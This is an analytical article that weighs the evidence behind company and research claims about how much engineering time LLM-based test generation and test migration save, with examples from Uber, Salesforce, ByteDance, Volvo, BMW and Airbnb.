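The title of a LangChain conference video, *How Uber Built AI Agents That Save 21,000 Developer Hours with LangGraph* (2025), does give a figure for time saved with AutoCover. LangChain makes LangGraph, the framework Uber used to build the tool, so it had a reason to advertise the result.

The 21,000-hour figure comes from a single remark in the talk *From Pilot to Platform*. Rastenis and his colleague Shirhatti said that the tool had helped raise "developer platform coverage by about 10%" and that this "maps to about 21,000 dev hours saved". They did not say over what period, or how they had converted coverage into hours.

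The word "maps" suggests a conversion rather than a measurement, presumably based on an estimate of how long engineers would have needed to reach the same coverage by hand. Uber made such conversions as a matter of policy. In 2024, Huda and Smith advised expressing the effect of AI projects in developer hours saved, so that the company could decide which ones to back. Rough estimates are good enough for ranking projects, but they don't show that any engineer had more free time.

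Converting coverage into time saved also assumes that engineers would have written the tests anyway, which is doubtful for old code. Rastenis and colleagues write that tests for old code accumulate slowly unless a company specifically assigns engineers to write them. Uber was running a drive to add tests to its old code when it released the first version, so engineers might have written some of the tests by hand. The rest are additional tests, which save no time.

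Even at face value, the saving is modest. Spread over the 5,000 developers that Rastenis and Shirhatti mentioned, 21,000 hours is about four hours each. That is roughly 0.2 percent of a developer's working time if the hours accumulated over a year, or about 2.6 percent if they accumulated over a month.

The speakers also mentioned an output of 5,000 tests a week. At that rate, 21,000 hours would mean nearly an hour saved per test if the figure covers one month, or about five minutes per test if it covers a year. It is also unclear who saved the hours. "Developer platform" may refer to Uber's group for internal tools, which had about 200 engineers in 2024. In that case, the saving would be about 105 hours per engineer.

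Rastenis is also the first author of the peer-reviewed paper, which Uber presented in 2026 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. The paper omits the 21,000 hours without explanation and gives no other figure for hours saved.

Uber has since stopped reporting "developer years saved", according to *Inside Uber's software factory*, a profile by Port, a company that sells tools for developers. The profile says Uber did so because the measure made engineers anxious about being replaced, because the baseline needed constant adjustment, and because business leaders wanted to hear about revenue and new features. Port bases this on a session by two Uber employees, Smith and Tibrewal, which DX published as *Uber's journey of measuring AI impact on developer productivity*. The decision was about the measure in general, not the AutoCover figure, but the baseline problem applies to both.

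### Sixty minutes with and without an LLM

Uber's figures lack a comparison, which an experiment can supply. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) asked students in a master's course on software testing to find as many bugs as possible in one hour. The students tested a Java library for storing collections of data, about 2,800 lines long and containing 37 bugs that researchers had added for an earlier study. They received the documentation and the compiled program but not the source code. They could use any LLM tool, and most chose ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot.

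Thirty-four students took part. Three withheld their data and one had not used an LLM, which left 30. The researchers compared these 30 with 48 students who had tested the same library by hand, also for an hour, in a study published in 2012.

| Average per person | With an LLM (30) | By hand, earlier study (48) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 | +119% |
| Branch coverage | 26% | 16% | +10 points |
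| Bugs found | 6.5 | 3.7 | +76% |
| False positives | 5.1 | 2.7 | +89% |

Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches, such as the two sides of an "if", that the tests run. The students with LLMs did better on every measure except false positives. Together they found 33 different bugs, compared with 24 for the earlier group, and only one of them found none, compared with seven in the earlier group.

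The number of tests grew faster than the number of bugs found, however. Per 100 tests, the LLM group found about 11 bugs and the earlier group about 14. The LLM group had slightly fewer false positives per 100 tests, 8.6 against 10, but it wrote more tests and so had more false positives in total, each of which somebody has to rule out. The ten students who found the most bugs with an LLM produced 78 false positives, while the ten best in the earlier group produced 23. One student wrote 31 tests that covered none of the library being tested, because they checked Java's built-in collections instead.

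The difference can be attributed to LLMs only to the extent that the two groups were otherwise alike. Both groups had the same program, bugs and time limit, which makes the comparison much better controlled than a survey. But the groups were more than a decade apart, and students were not randomly assigned to them. The later students may have learned testing differently or used better editors, and three of them could have hidden a poor result by withholding their data.

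That last problem is too small to explain the result. Even if all three had used an LLM and found no bugs, the average would fall from 6.5 to about 5.9, still well above 3.7. The other differences are harder to assess. Ramler and colleagues point to an earlier repetition in which professional developers did about as well as students, which suggests that the manual score does not vary much between groups. It seems safe to conclude that LLMs helped, but not that they account for the whole 119 percent.

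The library also favoured the LLMs because collections of data are standard textbook material, and LLMs have seen many tests for similar code in training. Since the students had no source code, the LLM had to take the expected results from the documentation. This kept it from copying bugs in the code into its tests, which is a danger for tools like AutoCover that read the code they test.

Everyone worked for exactly 60 minutes, so the experiment measured how many tests they wrote, not how much time they saved. At 59.3 tests an hour, a student with an LLM would write 27 tests in about 27 minutes and save 33 minutes, if the pace were steady and the tests equally useful. Neither is likely when an LLM can return twenty similar tests in one answer.

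False positives would also use up some of those 33 minutes. If ruling one out takes ten minutes, the 2.4 extra ones per person would take 24 minutes, although a student who stopped after 27 tests would probably have produced fewer. Measuring the time saved directly would require setting a fixed task, such as reaching a certain coverage, and timing it until the last false positive had been ruled out.

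A newer classroom experiment randomly assigned its participants but had no group working by hand. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) had 18 students use either general assistants such as ChatGPT or TestCompass, which points out what a student has not tested but does not write the tests. The general-assistant group produced more tests. On one of the two tasks, though, the TestCompass group covered a similar share of the requirements with significantly fewer tests, and most other measures of quality were comparable. A count like Ramler's 59.3 tests can therefore overstate what an LLM adds, because some of the additional tests check what others already check.

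### Coding agents in companies and in public projects

Salesforce, which makes business software, offers the most direct comparison of working time from a company. It had ordered its teams to reach 80 percent code coverage, and most did so by hand between January and April 2025. A team that started late used Cursor. Singh, Mehta and Ho report in *How Cursor AI Cut Legacy Code Coverage Time by 85%* that this team needed 4 engineer days per module, compared with 26 by hand, and finished 76 repositories.

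The company wanted the coverage regardless, so, unlike at Uber, the tests clearly replaced work that somebody would have had to do. This makes the claim about saved labour stronger, but it comes from an interview on Salesforce's own engineering blog, which does not explain how anyone measured the 26 days. If the average comes from other teams, they worked on different code and may have known it better. It is also unclear whether the 4 days include the false starts, when Cursor changed hundreds of files at once and the engineers had to undo all of it. They got better results by working on one class at a time.

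The savings were probably greatest on simple code. For files that only hold data, the team wrote a template and had Cursor repeat the pattern, which produced 180,000 lines in 12 days, or 15,000 a day. Singh and colleagues say that engineers manually reviewed all the generated code. To keep up, one person would have had to read nearly 1,900 lines an hour for eight hours a day, so either several people shared the work or they skimmed. The exercise also uncovered a faulty health check, which reported trouble only if two databases were both down, when it should have done so if either was.

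This was one team's account from August 2025, and the agents have improved a lot since. Research in 2026 has mostly looked at the tests agents write, not at how long the engineers work. The largest study, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), covers 114,134 changes that 391 Java projects on GitHub accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Coding agents had left traces in 18,375 of those changes.

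Milanese and colleagues compared changes of similar size within the same project and found that the odds of a change touching test code were 1.65 times higher with an agent. If half of the human changes in a project include test code, about 62 percent of comparable changes made with an agent would. Across all projects, about 60 percent of changes touched test code with or without an agent, but that comparison doesn't account for some projects testing more, or using agents more, than others.

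Changes made with agents more often added tests and less often modified or deleted old ones than changes made without them. In the 95 projects where the researchers could measure coverage, they found no difference in how well the two groups' tests covered the changed code. So agents seem to add tests without covering new code any better, and people still do more of the maintenance of old tests. Milanese and colleagues also cite a study by Dipongkor and colleagues of 4,882 changes by agents. When a change included both code and tests, the agent's tests increased coverage of the new lines in only 36 percent of cases in Java and 23 percent in Python. AutoCover's check for new coverage would filter out many of the tests that didn't, unless they covered a new situation.

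Agents sometimes write tests for their own use. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on agents in software development, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which agents tried to fix reported bugs. The agents wrote tests about as often when they failed as when they succeeded, and many of these tests were for observing what the program did rather than checking it. Telling the agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change how many bugs they fixed. An engineer who finds such tests in a finished change has more to read and gains little from reading them.

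Newer agents nevertheless write good tests when that is the task. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the tests from 240 public projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, each with a recent LLM, to write new ones. On average, each agent's tests caught more deliberately inserted bugs than the original human-written tests. This is a much stronger result than Uber got from the oldest version of Cursor in its comparison.

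Much of the lead came from the number of tests, with Claude Code typically writing more than seven times as many as the human developers. Each human test covered 8.5 lines of the program, compared with 2.2 for Claude Code and 3.7 for Cursor. Only Codex, OpenAI's agent, did better than people, with 11.6 lines. How much reviewers have to read therefore depends heavily on which agent the company picks. So does the computing time, since Claude Code took 8.5 times as long as Codex for every inserted bug its tests caught.

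The agents' lead also shrank as projects grew. On the largest projects, which had at most 10,000 lines of code, Codex only matched the human tests. Uber's code base has hundreds of millions of lines. A company can't assume that the average result will hold for its own code.

Pasternak and colleagues also examined the records of 675 Codex runs to see where the tests went wrong. In 15 percent, the agent left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested. In 56 percent, it never measured coverage, so it had no data on what its passing tests missed. In 11 percent, it kept tests with faulty expectations, including some that expected behaviour the agent itself had identified as wrong. A reviewer who checks only whether the tests pass will miss all three problems. The researchers then added warnings about these mistakes to Codex's instructions and reran it on 41 projects.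 Most measures improved, though the tests became slightly more repetitive.

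## Turning requirements and recorded use into tests

Unit-test generators start from code, but testers who check whole features often can't see the code and usually start from a sentence about what a user does and what should happen next. Turning that sentence into an automated test by hand can take hours, so a tool could save more time per test here than on unit tests. Several companies report very large savings, but nearly all of them compare the tool's running time with an estimate of how long the manual work takes.

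### Why the work is slow by hand

*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It covers NL2Test, a tool that researchers from Fudan University and the Chinese internet company ByteDance built to generate regression tests. The paper explains the tool with one scenario, in which a user clicks a hashtag in her feed, adds it to her favourites, then opens the list of favourite hashtags on her profile and expects to find it there. It describes the company using the tool only as a large consumer-facing internet company, but two of the five authors work at ByteDance.

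This takes the user a few seconds. The app depends on microservices, small programs that each handle one part of the service and exchange requests over a network. Documentation of these requests is often incomplete or out of date, so an engineer who wants to automate the scenario performs it once and records the traffic, meaning every request the app sends and every response it gets.

She then has to find the few requests that matter, because a single click may also load images, write logs and refresh recommendations. The recording for one scenario about a login pop-up contained 307 requests, and only two belonged in the test.

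Even the right requests can't simply be replayed, because some of their values change. The recorded request adds a hashtag to the favourites by its internal number, say, 4471, but next week the feed will show other hashtags. The script has to read the number from the feed each time and pass it on to the later requests. The engineer must also decide which field of which response proves that the hashtag is now a favourite. When the API or the workflow changes, she may have to go back to the traffic and repair the script.

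### How NL2Test builds the test

NL2Test needs the scenario in plain sentences and the recorded traffic. It first filters the traffic with fixed rules, without an LLM, to remove images, fonts, style files, technical handshakes between browser and server, and requests that the app repeats on a timer. Requests that the rules can't classify with confidence stay in, because a needed request is hard to recover once removed, while an unneeded one only gives the next step more to sort through.

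An LLM then matches the steps of the scenario to the remaining requests. It infers what each request is probably for and links each step to at most one request, keeping them in their original order. It may leave a step unmatched, because some steps only change what is on the screen. The engineer can see in the resulting list, for example, which request corresponds to "click to favorite the hashtag". You et al. found that mistakes were hard to spot when an LLM wrote the whole script directly.

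Next, the tool replaces fixed values with variables. An LLM picks out values that seem to be identifiers, such as the hashtag number 4471. Ordinary code searches the earlier responses for the same value and finds it in the feed. The match could be a coincidence, so the LLM has to confirm that both fields refer to the same thing. Templates then assemble the requests into a script.

Finally, an LLM proposes what to check at each step and where in the response to look, and ordinary code confirms that the field exists. In the hashtag test, the response to the "favorite" request must contain the app's own success code, 0, because the web's general success code, 200, shows only that the server handled the request. The profile list must then contain the hashtag number from the feed. The test does not compare the whole list with the recorded one or check timestamps, because both change from run to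 run and would cause false positives.

NL2Test copies fixed expected values from the recorded response, so a bug in that response can make the test expect the wrong value. The written scenario gives some protection because it states what should happen. An engineer also reviews the draft before adding it to the regression tests, which then run without an LLM.

People still write the scenario, perform it for the recording, and review and repair the draft test. You et al. found that engineers would rather have a rough draft that ran than a more accurate process that stopped halfway and needed manual repair.

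### What engineers kept

You et al. tried NL2Test on 51 regression scenarios for which senior engineers had written reference scripts. In 42 cases, the tool's script matched the reference in its requests, variables and checks. In eight others it found the right requests, but six scripts had missing or wrong checks and two failed to carry a value from one request to another. The tool failed completely only on the login scenario with 307 requests.

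One of the incomplete tests searched for the game "Dota2" and checked only that the list of results was not empty. The engineer's version also checked that "Dota2" appeared in the result's title, although the scenario did not include that check.

The amount of irrelevant traffic made little difference to accuracy. NL2Test exactly matched 16 of the 20 scenarios with five recorded requests or fewer, and 13 of the 17 with more than 50. The tool probably saves the most time on recordings with many requests, because those take a person the longest to sort through.

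The company began using NL2Test in March 2025. By December the tool had generated 3,196 tests, and engineers had added 2,730 of them (85.4 percent) to the main code. That share is about twice the acceptance rate of AutoCover's suggestions in Uber's code editor. The comparison favors NL2Test, though, because AutoCover suggests tests unprompted, while engineers who use NL2Test have already decided they want a test and recorded the traffic for it.

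The 85.4 percent adoption rate alone does not support You et al.'s conclusion that most tests needed little or no modification. An engineer can rewrite half a test before adding it, and You et al. do not report how much engineers changed. Someone also had to look at the 466 tests that engineers did not adopt.

Adoption varied widely between the company's business lines. Among the four with the lowest rates, it was 55.6 and 50 percent in two lines whose content changes in real time. There the tool found the right requests but could not write precise checks, so engineers wrote them by hand. Adoption was 30.8 percent and zero in the other two, which rely on binary protocols or on responses that arrive later through a separate call, instead of ordinary web requests. The tool could not isolate the relevant steps in these lines, and engineers rejected the scripts because repairing them was not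 worth the effort. A company can check which kind of traffic its products use before buying or building such a tool.

The monthly share of engineers using NL2Test rose from 8.5 percent in April to 44.9 percent in December, without any order from management. At its peak, the tool produced 57 percent of all new test cases in the organisation. For the first six months, engineers mainly tried it on less important features, and most of the growth came afterwards. Engineers would hardly have returned to a tool that took more time than it saved, so the growth is good evidence of some benefit, but it does not show how many hours they saved.

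### Three hours, one hour and 30 person-days

You and colleagues interviewed the leads of testing teams in eight business lines, and six gave clearly positive feedback. One lead recalled that automating a single endpoint (a server address that handles one kind of request) used to take three hours, and that automating several now takes one hour.

You and colleagues summarize this as a drop from three hours to one per scenario, but the lead gave the three hours per endpoint. Their 51 benchmark scenarios averaged 2.3 requests, so at three hours per endpoint, an average scenario would have taken about seven hours by hand. If it now takes one hour, the saving is about 85 percent, compared with 67 percent in the summary. The lead may have used "endpoint" loosely, though. The figure is also one person's recollection, and it is unclear whether the hour includes recording the traffic and reviewing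 the draft.

The other figure, from the company's internal measurements as of December 2025, is an average saving of about 30 person-days every two weeks compared with writing tests by hand. That is the work of about three full-time engineers. You et al. do not explain how the company measured this.

As a rough check on the number, if the rate had held for all nine months, the company would have saved about 585 person-days, or 4,680 hours at eight hours a day. Divided among 2,730 adopted tests, that is roughly 1.7 hours per test, close to the two hours that the "three hours to one" summary implies.

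This agreement is weak support, because somebody may have calculated the 30 person-days by multiplying the number of tests by an assumed saving of about two hours. The rate also can't have held for all nine months, since far fewer engineers used the tool in spring than in winter. If the figure describes December, it has to be divided by the number of tests adopted per fortnight that month, which was probably well above the nine-month average of about 140. At twice that average, the saving would be about 50 minutes per test.

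Both versions assume that engineers would otherwise have written the same tests by hand. The other team leads mostly described additional testing rather than time saved. One business line had no automated test cases before NL2Test and now has 30. Another raised the coverage of its most important APIs from about 15 percent to 100 percent.

Senior engineers wrote 51 reference scripts by hand, and NL2Test drafted scripts for the same 51 scenarios. The researchers report only how long NL2Test took, an average of 265 seconds per script. Timing the engineers as they wrote their scripts, and other engineers as they reviewed and corrected the drafts, could have largely shown how much time the tool saves.

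### Three smaller studies of usefulness

Three smaller industrial studies looked more closely at how much of the generated work people can use. In *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models*, Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues (2025) tested two tools based on GPT-4 Turbo at Critical TechWorks, an automotive software company. AutoUAT turns a user story, a short description of what a user wants and why, into acceptance scenarios in the *given, when, then* format. Test Flow turns those scenarios and the code of the web pages into scripts that run in a browser.

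The company offered AutoUAT to all staff for two months. They used it 166 times and gave feedback on 65 uses, calling the result useful in 62 cases. That is 95 percent of the responses but 37 percent of the uses, and people who got a poor result may not have filled in the form. One user's story described a switch that turns data collection on and off. AutoUAT added scenarios in which the server fails to respond, which the story had not mentioned, so the team designed an error screen, which improved the product but probably added work.

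For Test Flow, the researchers checked 50 generated test cases by hand. All 50 were valid code, but only 30 did what the scenario described. Four had small errors that took less than two minutes each to understand and fix. Another 12 failed because the story or scenario left out information the LLM needed, and they worked after the researchers added it and regenerated them. The last four were not worth repairing. The headline figure of 92 percent helpful tests includes the 12 that the researchers had to regenerate.

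Ferreira and colleagues do not report how long it took to find the missing information or to check the 50 tests. The checking time matters most for calculating the net time saved, because a reviewer has to read all 50 tests to find the 20 that are wrong. The researchers also surveyed 16 people, mostly developers, who expected the tool to speed up their work but had only seen a presentation and a demonstration of it.

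In *Can Generative AI Produce Test Cases?*, Wynn-Williams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2025) worked with a large car manufacturer on a narrower task. The manufacturer's engineers write tests as informal steps, such as "set key presence", and later translate them by hand into instructions for a test rig. The translation requires knowledge of the rig. For example, to simulate a key in the car, the script must switch on an override before setting its value.

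The researchers took 36 of these tests, cleaned them up and extracted 200 different steps, each with the engineers' translation. The best LLM reproduced the engineers' instructions exactly for 49.5 percent of the steps. For 64.5 percent it produced the same lines, though not always in the same order, so the true share of correct steps lies between the two.

An average test has 10.6 steps. If each step independently had a 64.5 percent chance of being correct, only about one test in 100 would be entirely correct. Errors probably cluster, which would leave more tests intact, but an engineer should still expect to correct about four steps in an average test. Whether that is faster than translating all 10.6 by hand depends on how quickly she can find the wrong ones, and the researchers did not time anyone.

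These results also depended on giving the LLM exactly the variables it needed for each step. Adding one irrelevant variable cut the success rate to between 20.5 and 24.5 percent. To keep its data confidential, the manufacturer allowed only models that ran on a secured machine, so the researchers tested small open models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. Much stronger models of this kind have appeared since. The choice of model matters a great deal. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey of 26 studies, gives an example from satellite software in which GPT-4 reached 90 percent and the small model Mistral-7B reached 20 percent on identical requirements.

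The third study, *Prompt-Based REST API Test Amplification in Industry* (Bardakci, Faes and colleagues, 2026), took place at one of Belgium's largest logistics companies. The researchers used ChatGPT-4o for test amplification, which means extending existing tests instead of writing new ones from scratch. They wrote one basic test for a warehouse service and asked ChatGPT for more tests, using three different prompts. The study covered six endpoints of that service.

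The three prompts produced 20 tests, all of which ran. One researcher edited them, and after its normal code review the company added 18 to its existing tests. The researcher edited only 24 lines of code, 21 of them for the prompt that asked for as many tests as possible. That prompt also gave the best result. Its 11 tests covered all of the API's operations, compared with one in six before.

The count of twenty-four lines leaves out much of the effort. The researchers had to cut the company's API description down to the parts that concerned this service. They also discarded generated code that duplicated existing code and connected the new scenarios to the company's own functions. Some tests failed because they logged in incorrectly or assumed that certain data already existed. Bardakci and colleagues acknowledge that counting lines may miss the mental effort of review.

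| Study | Design | Sample | Result | Human effort reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Company-wide trial of AutoUAT; manual check of Test Flow's output | 166 uses with 65 answers; 50 test cases | 62 answers "useful"; 30 test cases usable as generated | Under two minutes for each of four small fixes |
| Wynn-Williams and colleagues | Comparison with engineers' own translations | 200 steps from 36 tests | 49.5 to 64.5 percent correct under ideal conditions | None |
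| Bardakci and colleagues | Extension of a basic test inside a company | One service, six endpoints, three prompts | 18 of 20 tests adopted | 24 edited lines, no times |

None of the three studies measured how long the work took with and without the tool. Ferreira and colleagues measured mainly usefulness, Wynn-Williams and colleagues measured correctness, and Bardakci and colleagues measured the size of the edits.

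### Machine seconds and estimated hours

Four other industrial studies from 2025 and 2026 do give times. Fonseca, Lima and Faria (2025), in *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models*, generated acceptance tests for BMW's MyBMW app from tickets and code changes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs*, worked with Volvo Group to automate testing of a server in trucks that lets other programs read or change the vehicle's state, such as the cabin temperature. *Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (2025) describes a tool that writes tests for network equipment from published technical standards. Harnot, Komarnicki and colleagues (2026), in *EmbC-Test*, generated tests from software requirements at Hydac Software, a German company that develops embedded software.

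| Study | Work | Time with the tool | Time by hand | Source of the manual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | Acceptance tests for one ticket | 259 seconds | A full day | Remarks in a survey of nine staff |
| Wang and colleagues | Test cases for one vehicle API | 11 seconds | Usually about two hours | Estimates by four experts |
| *Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* | One test script | 9.1 minutes | 1.74 hours | Average from 12 experts |
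| Harnot and colleagues | Tests for 57 requirements | 19.2 hours, including corrections | 57 hours | A rate of about one test an hour |

Only the Hydac figure includes human work with the tool. The other three compare a machine's running time with a person's working time, so at best they measure the gross saving.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that their tool saves over 95 percent of the time. Five percent of an eight-hour day is 24 minutes, and the tool uses about four of them, so the claim holds only if people spend less than 20 minutes per ticket on preparation, review and repair. Across 13 tickets, the tool generated 52 page objects, the pieces of code that tell a test where to find the buttons and fields on a screen. Eleven needed manual changes, including seven that needed deeper restructuring. The researchers did not systematically record how often people stepped in, and they admit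 this could slightly overstate the gain.

The estimate of a full day saved is also uncertain. Several respondents wrote that the tool could save "up to one full day of work", which is the best case, and some of their comments were about page objects or routine maintenance. Saving half a day per ticket would still be a very good result.

At Volvo, the experts' estimates ranged from 0.1 to 3 workdays per API, so "about two hours" is a poor guide to any particular API. To compare quality, Wang and colleagues asked two engineers to write test cases by hand for 12 APIs. The engineers' tests passed for 87.5 percent of the APIs on average, and the tool's for 93 to 98 percent, depending on the LLM. The researchers don't report how long the engineers took, though those times could have replaced the estimates with measurements.

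Wang and colleagues write that the tool has effectively replaced a process that took two to three full-time engineers. On 193 new truck APIs, 23 of its tests failed, and 22 of those failures pointed to bugs in the software. The tool skips values that the documentation does not describe well enough, which lowers the share of values it tests by about 15 percentage points. It lists the skipped values for developers, and the 11 seconds do not include the time someone needs to follow up on that list.

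The network study's 1.74 hours is an average over 12 experts and applies only to writing scripts. Before that step, the tool designs the test cases, taking about 31 seconds for each. The researchers had no data on how long this design work takes by hand and relied on industry experience that it "typically takes hours".

Harnot and colleagues come closest to a net saving, with a reduction from 57 hours to 19.2, or 66 percent. Two experts reviewed a sample of the generated tests, accepting 38.9 percent as they were, asking for changes to 55.6 percent and rejecting 5.6 percent. The researchers then added an estimated correction time, which they do not state but which can be worked out from their other numbers. Generating 57 tests takes about 0.2 hours, and rewriting 5.6 percent of them at an hour each takes 3.2. That leaves about 15.8 hours for correcting roughly 32 tests, or 30 minutes per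 test.

This reconstruction includes no time for the 22 tests that the experts accepted unchanged, although somebody has to read a test before accepting it. Ten minutes of reading per test would reduce the saving to about 60 percent. If corrections took 45 minutes instead of 30, the saving would fall to about 52 percent even without the reading. The tool would probably still save a lot of time, but the exact figure depends on an assumption that nobody tested.

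These percentages also come from a small sample. They correspond to 7, 10 and 1 out of 18 judgements, or the same proportions of a multiple of 18, and they are for the version of the tool that the experts rated highest. The generated tests covered less code than the manual tests they were supposed to replace. They reached at most 67 percent line coverage and 43 percent branch coverage, compared with 93 and 76 percent for the company's own tests, which engineers had refined over months. Closing that gap would take some of the 38 hours saved.

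In *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025), an interview study with 15 practitioners, nine reported saving time on tasks that included searching for solutions and creating test cases. Only two mentioned less effort in creating tests, which is the saving that the industrial tools promise. Other participants may not have thought to mention it separately, since the interviewers collected opinions and did not time any work.

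Outsiders can rarely fill these gaps by repeating a study. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* found that most industrial studies publish overall results without the requirements or test data behind them. Liang and colleagues recommend that companies report the time people spend and the reasons for rejecting tests at each stage from generation to adoption.

In their review of related work, Ferreira and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that timed a junior tester turning written scenarios for eight web applications, 12 per application, into browser scripts. The tester took a median of 54 seconds per line of the scenario by hand, 45 with GitHub Copilot, and 47 with a single request to ChatGPT followed by manual corrections. When the tester could keep asking ChatGPT for improvements, the time fell to 38 seconds, about 30 percent less than by hand.

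This is much less than the 66 to 95 percent that the companies estimated, partly because the measurement included the time for corrections. The tools were also older, and ChatGPT did not receive the web pages' code, which Test Flow uses to find the right buttons. Current tools would probably save more. The sample was a single junior tester, and practice on the first scripts could have made the later ones faster.

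The manual times in this experiment were also low. At 54 seconds per line, automating a ten-line scenario takes nine minutes, while the experts in the industrial studies estimated hours or a day. The tester started from finished scenarios, but engineers at Volvo first had to compare documents from several teams to find out what each value meant. Much of the manual time in industry may therefore go into understanding the system before anyone writes a test. A tool that only writes scripts faster would leave most of that time unchanged, while NL2Test and the Volvo tool do part of that work.

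## Converting and maintaining existing tests

The tools in the last two sections write new tests, but most companies also have thousands of old ones, which take work to keep usable even when nobody is adding features. AI tools have saved a great deal of this work in one-off conversions from one testing framework to another. The evidence of savings is much weaker for tools that vendors say will repair tests continuously as the product changes.

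### What old tests cost

Old tests often stop working for reasons unrelated to bugs, such as changed screens, flakiness, or a test framework that nobody maintains any more. In the last case, companies must rewrite every test that depends on the framework before they can update their other software.

*Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration* (Leinen, Elsner and colleagues) measured how much developer time flaky tests took on a project at CQSE, a software company in Munich. The project had about 30 developers and a million lines of code, and the study used up to five years of test logs, code changes, tickets and tracked working time. Flaky tests took at least 2.5 percent of productive developer time, with 1.1 percent spent investigating failures, 1.3 percent repairing tests and 0.1 percent building monitoring tools. In a team of 30, that is about three quarters of one developer's working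 time.

CQSE found a cheap way to handle flaky tests without AI. Investigating a failed run by hand cost $5.67 on average, while automatically rerunning the failed test cost about 0.02 cents. The company now reruns failed tests up to five times instead of once, records which ones were flaky and repairs the worst. However, some flaky failures come from real bugs in the product, and reruns make those easier to ignore.

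*FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that repairs flaky tests automatically. Nineteen developers estimated how much time it had saved them per test. Eleven chose a day or less, six chose one to two days, and two chose two to four days. The estimates are for tests the tool had fixed, and the developers rated the underlying causes as only moderately complex. At CQSE, all repairs of flaky tests took about two working days a week, so even a large saving per test would amount to a small share of that team's time.

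Tests that a company neglects take far more work to update. Alégroth, Feldt and Kolström (2016), in *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry*, updated 22 scripts for an air-traffic system at Saab. The scripts identified buttons by their images, and Saab had used them so rarely that they no longer ran on the system's current version. The scripts had taken about 92 hours to write. Updating them took about 41 hours, and then adapting them to a closely related product took nine.

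Those figures are 45 and 10 percent of the original writing time. Alégroth and colleagues give 61.5 and 17.5 percent, apparently because they averaged the percentages for individual scripts. A script written in 20 minutes would then count as much as one that took ten hours. By either calculation, frequent small updates take much less time than a rare large one.

The researchers also tried to predict the effort for each script from the changes in the written test specification. Their predictions barely correlated with the time the work took (0.17 and 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). Most savings that companies report for AI conversions depend on this kind of estimate.

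### How Airbnb converted its Enzyme tests

React is a widely used framework for building web pages out of components, such as a checkout form. In 2015, Airbnb built Enzyme, which became the standard library for testing React components. According to the software company HubSpot, Enzyme effectively ended when the volunteer who had adapted it to React 17 announced that he would not adapt it to React 18.

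Many companies switched to React Testing Library. An Enzyme test can look inside a component, for example at the total that the checkout form holds in memory, while a React Testing Library test uses the page as a customer would. It finds the "Apply" button, presses it and reads the total on the screen. Many Enzyme commands have no direct equivalent, so converting a test often means rethinking it.

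Airbnb had written its new tests with React Testing Library since 2020 but still had nearly 3,500 files of Enzyme tests, which it could not delete without leaving large gaps in coverage. Covey-Brandt describes in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* how the company converted them in 2024, after a team at an internal hackathon had shown that LLMs could convert hundreds of files in a few days.

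An LLM first rewrote each file for React Testing Library. The pipeline then ran the tests with Jest, and after that checked the code with a linter, which flags bad style and common mistakes, and with the compiler. A file moved on only when it had passed the current check. If it failed, the pipeline sent the error messages and the latest version of the file back to the LLM and tried again, up to a set limit. Covey-Brandt calls this "brute force". Most simple and medium files were finished within ten attempts.

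Harder files needed more context, so the engineers expanded the requests to between 40,000 and 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process). A request could include up to 50 related files, such as the component's code, neighbouring tests by the same team and good examples of finished conversions. Choosing the right files helped more than refining the wording of the instructions.

The first full run converted 75 percent of the files in four hours and left nearly 900. For those, the engineers used a loop they called "sample, tune, sweep". The pipeline wrote a status note into every file, recording, for instance, that eight of the file's ten tests passed. The engineers picked five to ten files that had failed in the same way, adjusted the instructions and scripts until those files passed, and then reran the pipeline on all the remaining files. After four days, 97 percent of the files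 were done, some after 50 to 100 attempts. Engineers finished the last hundred or so by hand in another week, starting from the LLM's failed drafts.

Conversion suits this method because the old test already contains the correct result. If the old test expects €54 and the shop passes it, a new test that fails on the same shop is almost certainly wrong, so the tool can safely keep correcting it. A tool that writes tests from scratch lacks such a reference, so its retries can hide a bug. In the Airbnb pipeline, ordinary programs checked the new tests, so the LLM never evaluated its own output. The engineers could also compare coverage before and after the conversion.

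These checks would still miss a test that had become weaker. If the LLM drops the line that compares the total with €54, the test passes and coverage stays the same. A loop that retries until the test passes gives the LLM many chances to make that edit. Covey-Brandt writes that the conversion preserved the intent of the original tests but does not explain how Airbnb established this. Mutation testing on a sample of components could have shown whether the new tests caught the same inserted bugs as the old ones.

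### Six weeks against a year and a half

Airbnb had estimated that the conversion would take 1.5 years of engineering time by hand. It took six weeks, one-thirteenth of the estimate. *AI-Accelerated Migrations*, Covey-Brandt's later conference slides, divides the six weeks into four developer weeks of work and two of code review, and compares them with 1.5 developer years.

That ratio holds only if "six weeks" means six weeks of one person's work. The slides support this reading by using developer weeks throughout, as does the phrase "six weeks of engineering time" in the original post. But according to the post's headline, Airbnb finished "in just 6 weeks", which sounds like calendar time, and neither source gives the number of people involved. If two people worked full time for six calendar weeks, the ratio falls to 6.5, and with three it falls to about 4. The two readings agree if roughly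 one person worked on the project at a time.

Two developer weeks of review is 80 hours, or about 85 seconds for each of the 3,400 files. That is surprisingly short, so either the reviewers looked at many files only briefly, or the engineers who owned the tests did some reviewing that nobody counted.

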